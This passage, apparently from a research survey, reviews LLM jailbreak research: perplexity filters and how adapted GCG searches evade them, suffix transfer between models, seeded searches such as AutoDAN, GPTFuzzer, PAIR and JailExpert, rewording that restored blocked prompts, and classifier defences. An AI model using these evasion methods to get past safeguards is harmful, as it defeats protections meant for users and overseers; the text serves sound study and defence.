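An unreadable suffix is easy for a computer to notice. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model:

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁))

The sum runs over the *n* tokens of the text. It is the same calculation as GCG's loss, applied to the prompt instead of the answer and averaged over the tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 have a perplexity of about 1.4. If the model gave every token a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity would be 1,000. An early study by Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of GCG's strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

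Jain and colleagues built a filter that rejected any prompt whose perplexity was above the highest found in a set of harmful requests without suffixes. In tests with five open models from 2023, it caught every GCG prompt on four of them and 99% on the fifth. A second version, which checked short stretches of text separately, caught every GCG prompt on all five.

The filters also rejected many harmless prompts. On average, the first flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the second 8.9%, with a maximum of 16% on one model. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the second filter's average rate would produce nearly 890 false alarms for every attack. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop so many harmless requests, and suggested using the filter to pass suspicious prompts to other defences.

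An attacker who knows about the filter can try to avoid it. Jain and colleagues simulated this by adding the suffix's perplexity to the loss, so that the search had to find text that was both effective and probable. As they gave perplexity more weight, the success rate soon dropped below that of requests with no suffix. They contrasted this with image recognition, where attackers have routinely defeated such detectors. Because text is discrete, an optimiser has far less freedom to change the input, and GCG already needed five or six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images.

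Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They argued that Jain's group had tested weak attacks on models without much safety training, which created "a false sense of security". Their own filter blocked ordinary GCG suffixes, but they changed GCG to consider only replacements that would pass it. Across ten models from 2023 and 2024, the adapted attack succeeded in 24% of cases on average, compared with 28% for ordinary GCG without a filter.

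The studies disagree partly because their filters differed. Boreiko and colleagues estimated the probability of each token from the one before it, by counting pairs of tokens in a huge collection of text, and set their filter to pass 99.9% of ordinary text. Jain's filters used much more context and rejected far more harmless prompts, so they were harder to evade. Together, the studies suggest that a filter lenient enough for everyday use will stop careless attackers but not those who optimise against it.

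Boreiko's group got much higher rates from another attack, which changes tokens at random. It succeeded in 89% of cases without the filter and 82% when adapted to it. This attack also wraps the request in a fixed template, so the optimised string does not account for all of its success.

Perplexity filters don't help against fluent jailbreaks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six open models with 100 prompts that used role-play, invented scenarios and similar devices. In 3,000 tests across five thresholds, the perplexity check never triggered, and 346 jailbreaks succeeded. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers had defined this kind of jailbreak partly by its ordinary perplexity. Still, it shows how little fluent jailbreaks and optimised suffixes have in common for a defender. Later automated attacks such as AutoDAN aim for readable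 text, which gives them the same advantage as a persona prompt.

### How far suffixes transfer

In 2024, Meade and colleagues challenged the claim that suffixes transfer between models. They made new suffixes using the combinations of models that had worked best for Zou's group, and tested them on 13 open models. (The word "universal" in their title refers to models rather than payloads.) For each model, they subtracted the success rate without a suffix from the rate with one, so that a suffix got no credit for requests the model would have answered anyway. They counted negative results as zero.

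The suffixes transferred to some models but not others. On average, they had no effect on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B or one version of Starling 7B. These three had received safety training based on people's or models' preferences between answers, whereas most of the others had learned only from examples. Suffixes made for Llama 2 7B did not work reliably even on Llama 2 13B.

Direct attacks on Llama 2 also had little success, with suffixes made for the 13B version raising the attack success rate by an average of only four percentage points. Zou's group had reported a rate of 84% for a single suffix on the 7B version, but the two studies also used different requests and judges. Meade's group judged responses with a trained classifier and stopped each search after 24 hours at most. They stress that their results don't contradict the original ones, some of which they reproduced. These included the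 transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They conclude that GCG doesn't reliably find suffixes that work across many models, though such suffixes may exist.

Suffixes generalised better across requests to the same model. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) generated 1,200 suffixes for Google's Gemma 2, each from a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful instructions. Most also worked on requests they weren't made for, but the paper's example of a universal suffix need only succeed on 2% of the instructions, about 15. Some suffixes were much stronger than others.

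Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied the reasons in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. Zico Kolter, one of GCG's inventors, is among the paper's authors. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on four small models, and tried every suffix on the 99 other requests. That gave 990,000 combinations per model. They then measured each prompt against the model's refusal direction *v*, the average internal difference between harmful and harmless requests. The effect of a suffix is

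push = ⟨*a*, *v*⟩ − ⟨*a*′, *v*⟩

where *a* is the model's internal state after the request alone and *a*′ its state after the request and suffix. Suppose one request scores 6 on the refusal direction and another scores 9, and the model refuses anything above 4. A suffix with a push of 3 would jailbreak the first request but leave the second at 6, well inside the range of refusal. Real models have no such sharp limit, but the pattern was similar. Transfer was more common when a request scored low to begin with and when the suffix had a strong push. Similarity of meaning between two requests predicted it only weakly.

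This helps to explain why some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. It also fits the finding that suffixes made for Llama 3.2, which was hard to jailbreak, worked better on the more vulnerable Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. *Snare* (2026) similarly reports that suffixes made for Llama 3 8B transferred best to models of other designs.

Transfer also depends on first finding a working suffix, which has become harder on some newer models. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three open models directly and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The attacks succeeded 62.6% of the time on a model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% on Llama 3.2 1B and 4.0% on a model with 20 billion parameters. Checking only for refusal phrases gave a measured success rate of 93.3% on the smallest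 model.

Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, but the three models came from different developers and had different safety training. They also ran shorter searches than usual to save compute, which may have lowered the success rate most on the largest model. *AnchorRep* (2026) found direct success rates of 5% on Llama 3 8B and 77% on a Mistral model, and credits the difference to Meta's safety training. Boreiko's group found the opposite trend with size within one family, with success rates of 1% on Llama 3.2 1B and 24% on the 3B version.

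Their 1% is also far below the 39.9% that Tan's group measured on the same 1B model. Boreiko and colleagues used different requests. They also put a protective system message before each one, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

Hofer and colleagues ran the best recent test of transfer, although it concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. They took strings that had already worked on a small Qwen model, a choice that favours the attack, and tried them unchanged on seven other models. On the original model, strings made for a single task succeeded in 61.3% of cases, and strings made for many tasks succeeded in 47.5%. The rates were between 22% and 36% on larger Qwen models, below 2% on three closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and at most 7.7% on a closed model from Google.

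This fits the finding of Angell and colleagues that jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent text similarly. It also supports Zou and colleagues' explanation for their strong results on GPT-3.5. An attacker without an open model that resembles the closed target would have to query the target directly, which GCG cannot do because it needs the model's gradients.

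## Automated search that starts from human prompts

Seeded search is automated search for jailbreaks that starts from prompts or strategies people wrote. It takes one that has worked before, or nearly worked, and tries to improve it. GCG starts from arbitrary filler instead, so its suffixes aren't based on the wording of earlier jailbreaks. For the question about *Hamlet*, a seeded search might take a prompt from a forum, generate dozens of variants and keep the ones that get the chatbot to reveal the ending.

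Seeded searches are distinguished by their human-written starting point, not by their search method. Several use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, selects the better ones and recombines them. But a genetic algorithm can also produce suffixes without any human text. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes one such attack, by Raz Lapid and colleagues, as a black-box version of GCG.

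A seeded search can use human work as text, as instructions to a model that writes the jailbreaks, or as a store of earlier attacks. In all these cases, the evidence that the resulting jailbreaks descend from human work is unusually good, because researchers have to describe what they fed into their programs.

### AutoDAN's starting text and objective

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is short for "Automatically generating DAN-series-like jailbreak prompts". (This is a different group from Liu, Deng and colleagues, who tested the JailbreakChat prompts.) The paper cites walkerspider's Reddit post as the source of the DAN series. Its search starts from a DAN prompt labelled "Handcrafted DAN", which doesn't specify the version.

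GPT-4 first rewrites the DAN prompt many times to create a varied population. The program then scores each variant by how likely it makes an affirmative opening, using the formula from GCG, which the paper credits to Zou and colleagues. The best variants go through to the next round unchanged. The program draws the parents of the remaining variants at random, choosing prompt *i* with probability

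P(*i*) = exp(*S*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*S*ⱼ)

where *S* is the score. This looks more complicated than it is. The score is the logarithm of the opening's probability, so exp(*S*) is just that probability. If three prompts produce the opening with probabilities of 3%, 1% and 1%, the program picks the first one 60% of the time.

Pairs of parent prompts then swap sentences, and GPT-4 occasionally rewrites one of the results. A separate step replaces individual words with near-synonyms from prompts that scored better. The search ends when the model's answer contains no refusal phrase, or after a set number of rounds. Like GCG, AutoDAN needs access to the model's token probabilities, but it doesn't use the gradient to choose words.

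The researchers tested AutoDAN on 520 harmful requests, adding its components one at a time. The table shows success rates on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, scored separately by a check for refusal phrases and by GPT-4.

| Attack | Phrase check | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DAN prompt, no search | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| GCG | 45.4% | 43.1% |
| Genetic search from a generic instruction | 27.3% | 28.1% |
| The same, starting from DAN | 41.5% | 42.1% |
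| With rewriting by GPT-4 | 56.2% | 58.5% |
| With word replacement (full AutoDAN) | 60.8% | 65.6% |

Starting the search from DAN added 14 percentage points to the success rate under either judge, far more than chance would plausibly produce with 520 requests. It also shortened the average search from 838 to 767 seconds. DAN itself almost never worked on Llama 2, so it helped by giving the search a good starting point. Rewriting by GPT-4 added about as much as DAN did, although the gain from each component can depend on the order in which the researchers add them.

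The comparison probably understates how much AutoDAN depends on human prompts. The "generic instruction" was a text of similar length that told the model to act as an assistant who answers every query, which is already most of the idea behind a persona prompt. The experiment therefore measures the advantage of DAN's wording over another human-written instruction to comply. Liu, Xu and colleagues did not try starting the search from meaningless text.

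Another 2023 paper also calls its attack AutoDAN. *JailbreakZoo*, a survey of jailbreaks by Jin, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes this other AutoDAN as a refinement of GCG. It uses the gradient to write a suffix from scratch, token by token, and favours probable tokens so that the result is readable. It is therefore an optimised suffix attack rather than a seeded search, and the shared name is not evidence that it reuses any text from DAN.

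### GPTFuzzer and the JailbreakChat prompts

Fuzzing, a software testing method that dates from 1990, feeds a program large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to chatbots, using human-written jailbreaks as the inputs and recording which ones produced a forbidden answer. Yu, Lin and colleagues modelled their system on AFL, a widely used fuzzer.

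Yu and colleagues took their seed prompts from the JailbreakChat prompts that Liu, Deng and colleagues had collected. They left out prompts tied to one particular question, so that each seed could be used with any question, and condensed each prompt that needed several messages into a single message. This left 77 of the original 78 prompts, so nearly all the seeds still relied on some form of pretending, and they included at least three of the four numbered DANs that Liu, Deng and colleagues had compared.

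In each round, the system picks a seed prompt and has ChatGPT rephrase, shorten or extend it, write a new one in a similar style, or merge it with another prompt. If the new prompt gets a forbidden answer, the system adds it to the pool of seeds for later rounds.

Picking the right seed is a problem of its own, because a program that always chose the most successful one would never find out whether the others had potential. One common solution gives each seed the score

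*r* + *c* √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

where *r* is the seed's average success so far, *n* is how often the program has picked it, *N* is the number of rounds and *c* sets the value of exploration. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and the program has run for 100 rounds. A seed with an average of 0.4 that has had 39 turns scores 0.64, while a seed with an average of 0.2 that has had only three turns scores 0.96 and goes next. Even so, Yu and colleagues found that this rule kept returning to the descendants of a few early successes. They replaced it with one that reduces the reward as a line of descent gets longer. With the new rule, the best prompt worked on 60% of 100 questions put to Llama 2 7B, compared with 55% under the old rule and 37% when the program picked seeds at random. The best of the original human prompts had worked on 20%.

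To find out how much the seeds mattered, the researchers grouped them by how well they had worked on Llama 2 before the search. They tried each group on the 46 questions that no human prompt had got the model to answer, with up to 500 attempts per question. They also ran a longer search of 50,000 attempts for a single prompt that would work on as many of the 100 questions as possible.

| Seeds | Number | Hard questions answered | Average attempts | Best prompt, 100 questions |
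|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 | 60% |
| Had worked at least once | 30 | 45 of 46 | 106 | 47% |
| Five most successful | 5 | 46 of 46 | 22 | 57% |
| Had never worked | 47 | 21 of 46 | 359 | 53% |

Good starting prompts made the short searches much faster, but the long search found a prompt that worked on more than half of the questions even when it started from prompts that had never worked on Llama 2. The researchers suggest that these prompts still contained useful techniques, and that the model might have been trained to recognise their original wording. This is plausible, since most of them did work on ChatGPT.

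The experiment compares good human prompts with bad ones but includes no search without them, so it can't show that human prompts are necessary. Yu and colleagues do list the dependence on human prompts as a limitation. They found that the new prompts often shared expressions and structures with the seeds and rarely introduced a new kind of attack. Defenders may therefore still be able to recognise prompts derived from a known jailbreak.

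The search itself also contributed to the results. For comparison, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the best human prompt five times, following the method of *MasterKey*, without using the results of one attempt to guide the next. These rewrites did about as well as the human prompts.

AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer were probably developed independently, although both use a language model to rewrite human jailbreaks, recombine the results and keep whatever works. *GPTFUZZER* appeared in September 2023 and *AutoDAN* in October, which left little time to read the first paper, build a similar system and test it. *AutoDAN* also doesn't cite *GPTFUZZER*, though that alone doesn't prove independence. The two groups probably had the same idea because both had access to a public stock of jailbreaks and a chatbot that was good at rewriting text.

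### PAIR and TAP: strategies written into instructions

In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), one language model attacks another. The attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If not, the attacking model receives the failed exchange and writes a new version. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) ran thirty parallel conversations of at most three rounds each, which allowed up to 90 attempts per harmful request. PAIR needs only black-box access because it uses only the target's answers.

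The human contribution to PAIR is the attacking model's system message, not a forum prompt. Chao and colleagues wrote three versions, based on logical appeal, endorsement by an authority and role-play. They took these strategies from an earlier paper, so the role-play is only weak evidence of a link to DAN. The messages also contain examples of possible attacks and explain why they might succeed. *All in How You Ask for It* calls these instructions "highly sophisticated and complex", and writing them took much of the skill that people had previously used to write jailbreaks themselves.

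Chao and colleagues also compared PAIR with human jailbreaks. On the version of GPT-4 released in January 2024, PAIR got the model to comply with 48% of 100 harmful requests, while ten of the best prompts from JailbreakChat averaged 3%. PAIR had 90 chances to adapt each request, whereas the 3% is an average for single fixed prompts, and Chao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not necessarily fair. PAIR's true rate may have been higher than 48%, because in a check against three human annotators, their judge missed 47% of the jailbreaks and wrongly counted 7% of the other answers as jailbreaks.

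Robey's doctoral dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), includes a test of PAIR without the example responses or the instructions on how to improve a prompt. This test shows how much coaching the attacking model needs. It does not isolate the value of the three strategies, which would require an attacking model that receives only the goal. Even that model might be influenced by human prompts, because it could have learned about DAN if its training data included web pages from 2023.

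TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) is a direct descendant of PAIR, and it keeps PAIR's method of having one model revise requests to another. PAIR revises a prompt once per round, while TAP produces *b* revisions of each prompt and uses an evaluator model to help discard the less promising ones until at most *w* remain. With *b* = 2 and *w* = 4, four prompts become eight and then four again. *Tree of Attacks* (2023) states that setting *b* to 1 and switching off the pruning gives PAIR back. TAP's additions to PAIR don't require any new human jailbreaks.

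### Stores of past attacks

AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and PAIR start afresh on each new model. Later systems keep a record of what has worked. AutoDAN-Turbo, from 2024, shares two authors, Xiaogeng Liu and Chaowei Xiao, with AutoDAN. Its subtitle calls it "a lifelong agent for strategy self-exploration", and it collects strategies it has discovered itself. The name therefore reflects a link between research projects and doesn't mean that the system starts from DAN's text.

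JailExpert uses prompts that succeeded in other attacks. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, ran four existing methods on a benchmark of harmful requests and stored the successful prompts. The methods were GPTFuzzer; the attacks from *Jailbroken*, by Wei and colleagues; ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it in an invented scenario; and CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request. Each record contains the original request, the full prompt, the template, how the method altered the request, and counts of successes and failures.

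To organise the store, the researchers used a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, Φ. They subtracted the numbers for the request from those for the complete jailbreak:

Δ = Φ(jailbreak) − Φ(request)

The payload appears in both texts, so the difference between them, Δ, mainly reflects what the exploit added. Two jailbreaks that put different questions into the same fictional scene should therefore have similar values of Δ. The system groups its records by Δ, tries a typical exploit from the most promising group and updates the counts after each attempt.

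JailExpert succeeded in 90% of cases on average across seven models from 2023 and 2024. AutoDAN-Turbo, the best of the earlier attacks in the comparison, averaged 73%. (The paper's text puts every earlier attack below 70%, which contradicts its own table.)

Without the stored records, JailExpert's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell by more than 60%. The records were therefore essential, but they came from several sources, so this result does not show how much the human prompts contributed. In a further test on the same model, JailExpert succeeded 52% of the time with records from GPTFuzzer alone, whose seeds came from JailbreakChat. It succeeded 78% of the time with records from ReNeLLM alone, and 96% with records from all four sources. Prompts descended from JailbreakChat were therefore useful on that model, but were not the most important source.

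Wang and colleagues also restarted GPTFuzzer with 48 prompts from its own earlier successes instead of the original 77, and it worked better and faster on Llama 2 7B. The new prompts were not necessarily in their human authors' words, but the search still depended on the original texts because GPTFuzzer had produced all 48 from human seeds. The automated platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) likewise drew on techniques that people had already invented, though it shows that such systems can now run jailbreaks with little human help.

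### A family tree or a network?

AutoDAN is hard to place in a family tree that allows each technique only one parent, because it draws on both DAN and GCG. If it were listed under DAN, as an automated continuation of the Reddit series, readers would not see that it needs access to a model's token probabilities. Listing it under GCG, as a new kind of optimiser, would leave unexplained why its prompts read like DAN and why they pass a filter that catches gibberish. The evidence for both links is strong, since the paper names the sources of its starting text and its objective, and the experiment with the generic instruction shows that the starting text made a difference.

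The lineage could still be drawn as a tree if each tree followed only one kind of inheritance. AutoDAN would sit under DAN in a tree of texts and under GCG in a tree of search objectives. This works for AutoDAN because all of its variants come from one prompt, so when two of them swap sentences, both parents lead back to the same ancestor.

GPTFuzzer, however, can merge two prompts by different people, so the result has two ancestors even if we consider only the text. When the researchers restricted the system to one kind of change at a time, merging produced the best results, with a prompt that worked on 47% of the questions, compared with 23% to 39% for the other changes. The paper nevertheless draws the search as a set of trees, each with a human seed at its root, which leaves out the second parent of every merged prompt.

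A network can show both parents. The table lists the links for which a paper names its source.

| Later technique | Source | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | DAN | Starting text |
| AutoDAN | GCG | Objective |
| GPTFuzzer | JailbreakChat prompts | Starting texts |
| GPTFuzzer | AFL | Search procedure |
| PAIR | An earlier paper on persuasion strategies | Content of the instructions |
| TAP | PAIR | Search procedure |
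| JailExpert | GPTFuzzer, *Jailbroken*, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon | Successful prompts |

Ten links lead to these five techniques. A tree could keep only one link to each technique, so it would drop five of the ten links.

Grouping jailbreaks by method helps in comparing how they work, but it doesn't reliably show which techniques descended from which. Jin and colleagues' survey divides attacks on language models into five categories and puts AutoDAN in a different one from both DAN and GCG. AutoDAN shares its category with GPTFuzzer, from which it probably took nothing.

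A network of jailbreak techniques with a line for every citation would connect nearly everything. A line should therefore show that something specific, such as a text, a formula or a procedure, passed from one technique to another. By that standard, there should be no line from DAN to PAIR, even though both use role-play.

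## How defences changed jailbreak prompts

A common explanation for why people kept making new jailbreak techniques is that defences forced them to. *Do Anything Now* describes a "continuous cat-and-mouse game" between developers and the people who write jailbreaks. On this view, developers taught their models to reject DAN, attackers moved on to another kind of prompt, and they developed each later family of techniques to get around the defence before it.

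### What the claim requires

A defence can only have caused a new kind of jailbreak if the defence came first and the new jailbreak differs from the old one in the feature the defence targeted. If a developer blocks the name DAN and the next prompt keeps the name but adds a longer story, the block probably didn't cause the change. Other causes must also explain the change less well. For example, people write jailbreaks for fun, academics gain from publishing new attacks, and models that accept longer inputs make new attacks possible.

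A defence can also change which jailbreaks people use without leading anyone to invent a new one. Suppose a forum has a hundred prompts, ninety of which ask the model to play a character, and a developer trains the model to refuse those ninety. If users drop whatever fails, only the other ten remain. The users then appear to have moved on to a new technique, even though nobody has written a new prompt.

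The main families of jailbreak give little support to the claim that defences drove new techniques. GCG's search procedure came from research on adversarial examples, most of it older than ChatGPT. Skeleton Key avoids the role-play that Claude v1.3 had learned to reject, but Russinovich traced the idea to a Llama 3 response, not to a persona prompt that had stopped working. Many-shot jailbreaking needs a model that can read a very long series of examples, so longer input limits explain it better than any defence does. AutoDAN is the best candidate for a technique shaped by defences, because it aimed for readable prompts shortly after researchers had proposed perplexity filters against GCG's gibberish.

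### Prompt length and ChatGPT updates

Defences might still have changed prompts within a family. *Do Anything Now* found that jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times the length of ordinary prompts, and that the monthly average peaked in June, September and November 2023. OpenAI released more capable versions of ChatGPT with stronger security features in the same months. The researchers conclude that attackers tend to lengthen their prompts to evade safeguards.

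Monthly averages can't show whether the updates or the longer prompts came first. The match also depends on which updates are counted, since OpenAI's chief technology officer had spoken of weekly updates. Longer prompts did not clearly work better. Among the tested prompts, the rank correlation between length and success was 0.156, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about a quarter of the time (*p* = 0.257). But the test used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so length may have mattered more against later versions.

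The September and November peaks may partly reflect the shift in September from Reddit and Discord to websites such as FlowGPT. The "Narrative" family, which appeared only on FlowGPT, averaged 1,050 tokens, and its distinctive terms include "rpg" and "player". When Piet and colleagues reused the collection, they set aside 1,036 FlowGPT entries as single-purpose role-plays, often long stories meant to produce explicit content. The writers of these entries wanted the story itself, so entertainment explains them better than defences do.

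A change in the mix of prompts can raise the average length even if nobody lengthens a prompt. If forum prompts average 400 tokens and stories average 1,000, the overall average rises from 460 to 700 tokens when the share of stories grows from 10% to 50%.

Longer context windows, which let a model read more text at once, explain little of the growth in jailbreak length. The average jailbreak was far shorter than the roughly 4,000 tokens that the original ChatGPT could handle.

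Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, found no sign that attempts were becoming more elaborate. They collected 2.2 million conversations from six datasets and used a sample of about 104,000 to compare features such as length, variety of vocabulary and predictability. Their measure of difference was Cliff's delta:

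δ = P(*X* > *Y*) − P(*X* < *Y*)

Here *X* and *Y* are values from two randomly chosen messages, one from each group. Users' messages in successful jailbreaks were longer than those in ordinary conversations, with a delta of 0.20. Ignoring ties, this means the jailbreak message was longer in 60% of pairs. Only two of the other 35 comparisons differed by more than 0.15 in either direction.

In the one dataset that covered a long enough period, the complexity of users' messages hardly changed. The toxicity of the chatbot's answers fell in June 2023 (δ = −0.217) and mostly stayed lower. Creo and colleagues attribute the fall to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and argue that their results contradict the idea of an escalating arms race.

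However, the study counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the chatbot's messages were toxic. An exchange of insults would count, while a polite persona prompt that produced dangerous instructions might not. Attackers can also change technique without writing more complex prompts. Skeleton Key, for example, is no more elaborate than DAN. The study is evidence that jailbreak attempts did not grow steadily more complex, but it doesn't show that defences didn't change them.

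### The retest of November 2023

*Do Anything Now* provides more direct evidence of a defence. The researchers tried the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5, with these success rates:

| Version (2023) | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
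| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

On the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts from large families (70.9%) had a success rate below 10%. Three prompts from the small families still had a success rate above 80%.

The November model answered forbidden questions about four times as often without a jailbreak as with an average prompt from a large family of jailbreaks. It also refused harmless questions, such as the sum of 1 and 1, when the researchers attached jailbreak prompts that no longer worked, so it was evidently reacting to the prompts rather than the questions. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

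This safeguard came too late to have produced the large families, all eleven of which first appeared between 8 January and 16 August 2023. Four of them appeared between the March and June versions, when the old prompts still worked about as well as before. The researchers suggest that patches may have ended the spread of the "Basic" family, but its last recorded prompt dates from 11 October, almost four weeks before the November version.

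There are two reasons for caution. The ChatGPT website may have had protections that the tested versions lacked. The researchers also stopped collecting prompts in December 2023, so any family written in response to the November safeguard would have had little time to reach nine prompts, the minimum for a large family.

The researchers next tested whether the safeguard would detect altered versions of the prompts. They translated the prompts into Chinese and back, had a language model paraphrase them, or added random typing errors. The highest success rate rose from 47.7% to 51.7% with errors in 1% of the words, 77.8% with errors in 5%, and 85.7% with errors in 10%. On average, they needed fewer than ten altered versions of a prompt to improve on the original.

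These figures describe only the most effective prompts. The average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 26.9% and 38.8%, depending on the method, regaining at most about half of what it had lost since March. Adding more errors did not always help, as the average was 38.8% with errors in 5% of the words but 27.9% with errors in 10%.

The results suggest that the safeguard relied heavily on recognising particular texts. Suppose a chatbot is meant to withhold the ending of *Hamlet* and has learned to reject a prompt that asks it to play a theatre usher. If it recognises only the text, it may refuse to give the usher's opinion of the weather, yet reveal the ending when the prompt contains a few misspellings. A chatbot that recognised the user's intent would discuss the weather and withhold the ending under either spelling. The November model refused to do simple sums, which is typical of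 recognising text. But rewording did not restore the old success rates, so the safeguard had probably learned something more general than exact wording.

A defence of this kind encourages attackers to reword an existing prompt rather than look for a new idea, because the old idea still works in a different form. It would therefore tend to add versions to an existing family of prompts without starting a new one. The DAN series that Liu, Deng and colleagues tested fits this pattern, although their results could not show that bans caused the changes.

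### A detector that retrains itself

Piet and colleagues measured how quickly jailbreaks diverged from the examples used to train a detector. They trained a small language model to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts, using the first month of a ten-month dataset from 2023, and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Each week, another version of the detector labelled that week's prompts, added them to its training data without checking the labels, and retrained on the enlarged set. With a limit of one false alarm per thousand harmless prompts, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged detector. Retraining with human labels did no better.

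A detector can train on its own labels in this way only if new jailbreaks resemble earlier ones. Suppose each week's prompt keeps 90% of the previous week's recognisable wording. After ten weeks, only 35% of the original wording remains (0.9¹⁰), so a detector trained only on the original may miss the prompt. A detector retrained every week has already been trained on the previous week's version, which shares 90% of the current wording. If attackers suddenly switched to unrelated prompts, the detector would label them harmless and then train on those wrong labels.

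Gradual drift is therefore consistent with people copying earlier prompts and altering them slightly. How often the detector retrained also mattered. When Piet and colleagues started with only one week of human labels and allowed three false alarms per thousand, the detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks if it retrained weekly. It caught 95.5% if it retrained every two months, no better than a detector that never retrained.

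But the dataset made the drift look smoother. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 exploits on JailbreakChat. Piet and colleagues had no record of how often people used each exploit, so they simulated ten uses a day, favouring exploits that had many votes or were gaining them quickly. They also dated each exploit's first appearance to the day it received the most net votes, even if its author had posted it earlier. The detector therefore received the same exploits repeatedly with different payloads, and some of the drift reflects changes in popularity. Copying explains the gradual changes well, but the dataset doesn't isolate its effect.

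The study also excluded jailbreaks that take several turns, optimised attacks, exploits written for a single payload, and attackers who try to avoid the detector. Because the data included nobody who was reacting to the detector, the study could not test whether defences drive change. In a separate test, the detector caught only 14% of the GCG prompts that had produced harmful answers, and 10% of those from one of the two attacks called AutoDAN.

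Piet and colleagues did much better on these unfamiliar attacks with a system that judged prompts by their effects. When a prompt produced a harmful answer, the system removed the payload and tried the remaining text with ten other forbidden requests. If the answers contained at least five different kinds of harm, it classified the text as a jailbreak. It caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. *DARWIN* (2026) criticises several prominent guard models, separate models that screen a chatbot's traffic, for staying fixed after deployment, like the unchanged detector.

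### The academic reward for novelty

The detector failed on GCG and AutoDAN, which both came from researchers, who may have their own reasons for inventing attacks. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, an image collection on which researchers competed for the best recognition scores. Rando also complains in the full post, *do not write jailbreak papers*, that most jailbreak papers look the same. If so, the competition mostly produces variants of existing attacks rather than new ideas.

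In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) argues that academic incentives favour attacks. An attack paper can succeed by showing one new failure, while a defence has to withstand many attacks and keep the system useful. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences.

The imbalance varies by field. Security venues had published about twice as many attack papers as defence papers, but four leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) had published more on defences. The counts cover AI security in general, so they are weak evidence of why anyone wrote a particular jailbreak. Researchers seeking novelty may still have been responding to defences, because a paper that breaks a new defence is also novel.

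### Classifiers outside the model

Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. One classifier reads the user's input, and another reads the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it at any token, so the defence does not rely on the chatbot to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes training them on examples that language models generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For a theatre's chatbot, the list might permit a discussion of Hamlet's character but forbid saying who dies. The training data also included translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques, to teach the classifiers to recognise the content in many forms.

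An output classifier weakens persona prompts because changing what the chatbot will write is no longer enough. The chatbot may play the gossiping usher and begin with "Of course", but the classifier can still cut it off when it starts to reveal the ending.

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The bounty covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of 405 people invited, about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards.

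None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five. Participants tried role-play and DAN templates, among many other methods, but in the most serious reports they mostly disguised the question as a harmless one or drew out very long answers that scored well in the grading. None of the successes used established universal jailbreaks such as many-shot jailbreaking. The more effective attackers had shifted their effort from the jailbreak template to the harmful question itself, which JailbreakChat users could paste into a template unchanged.

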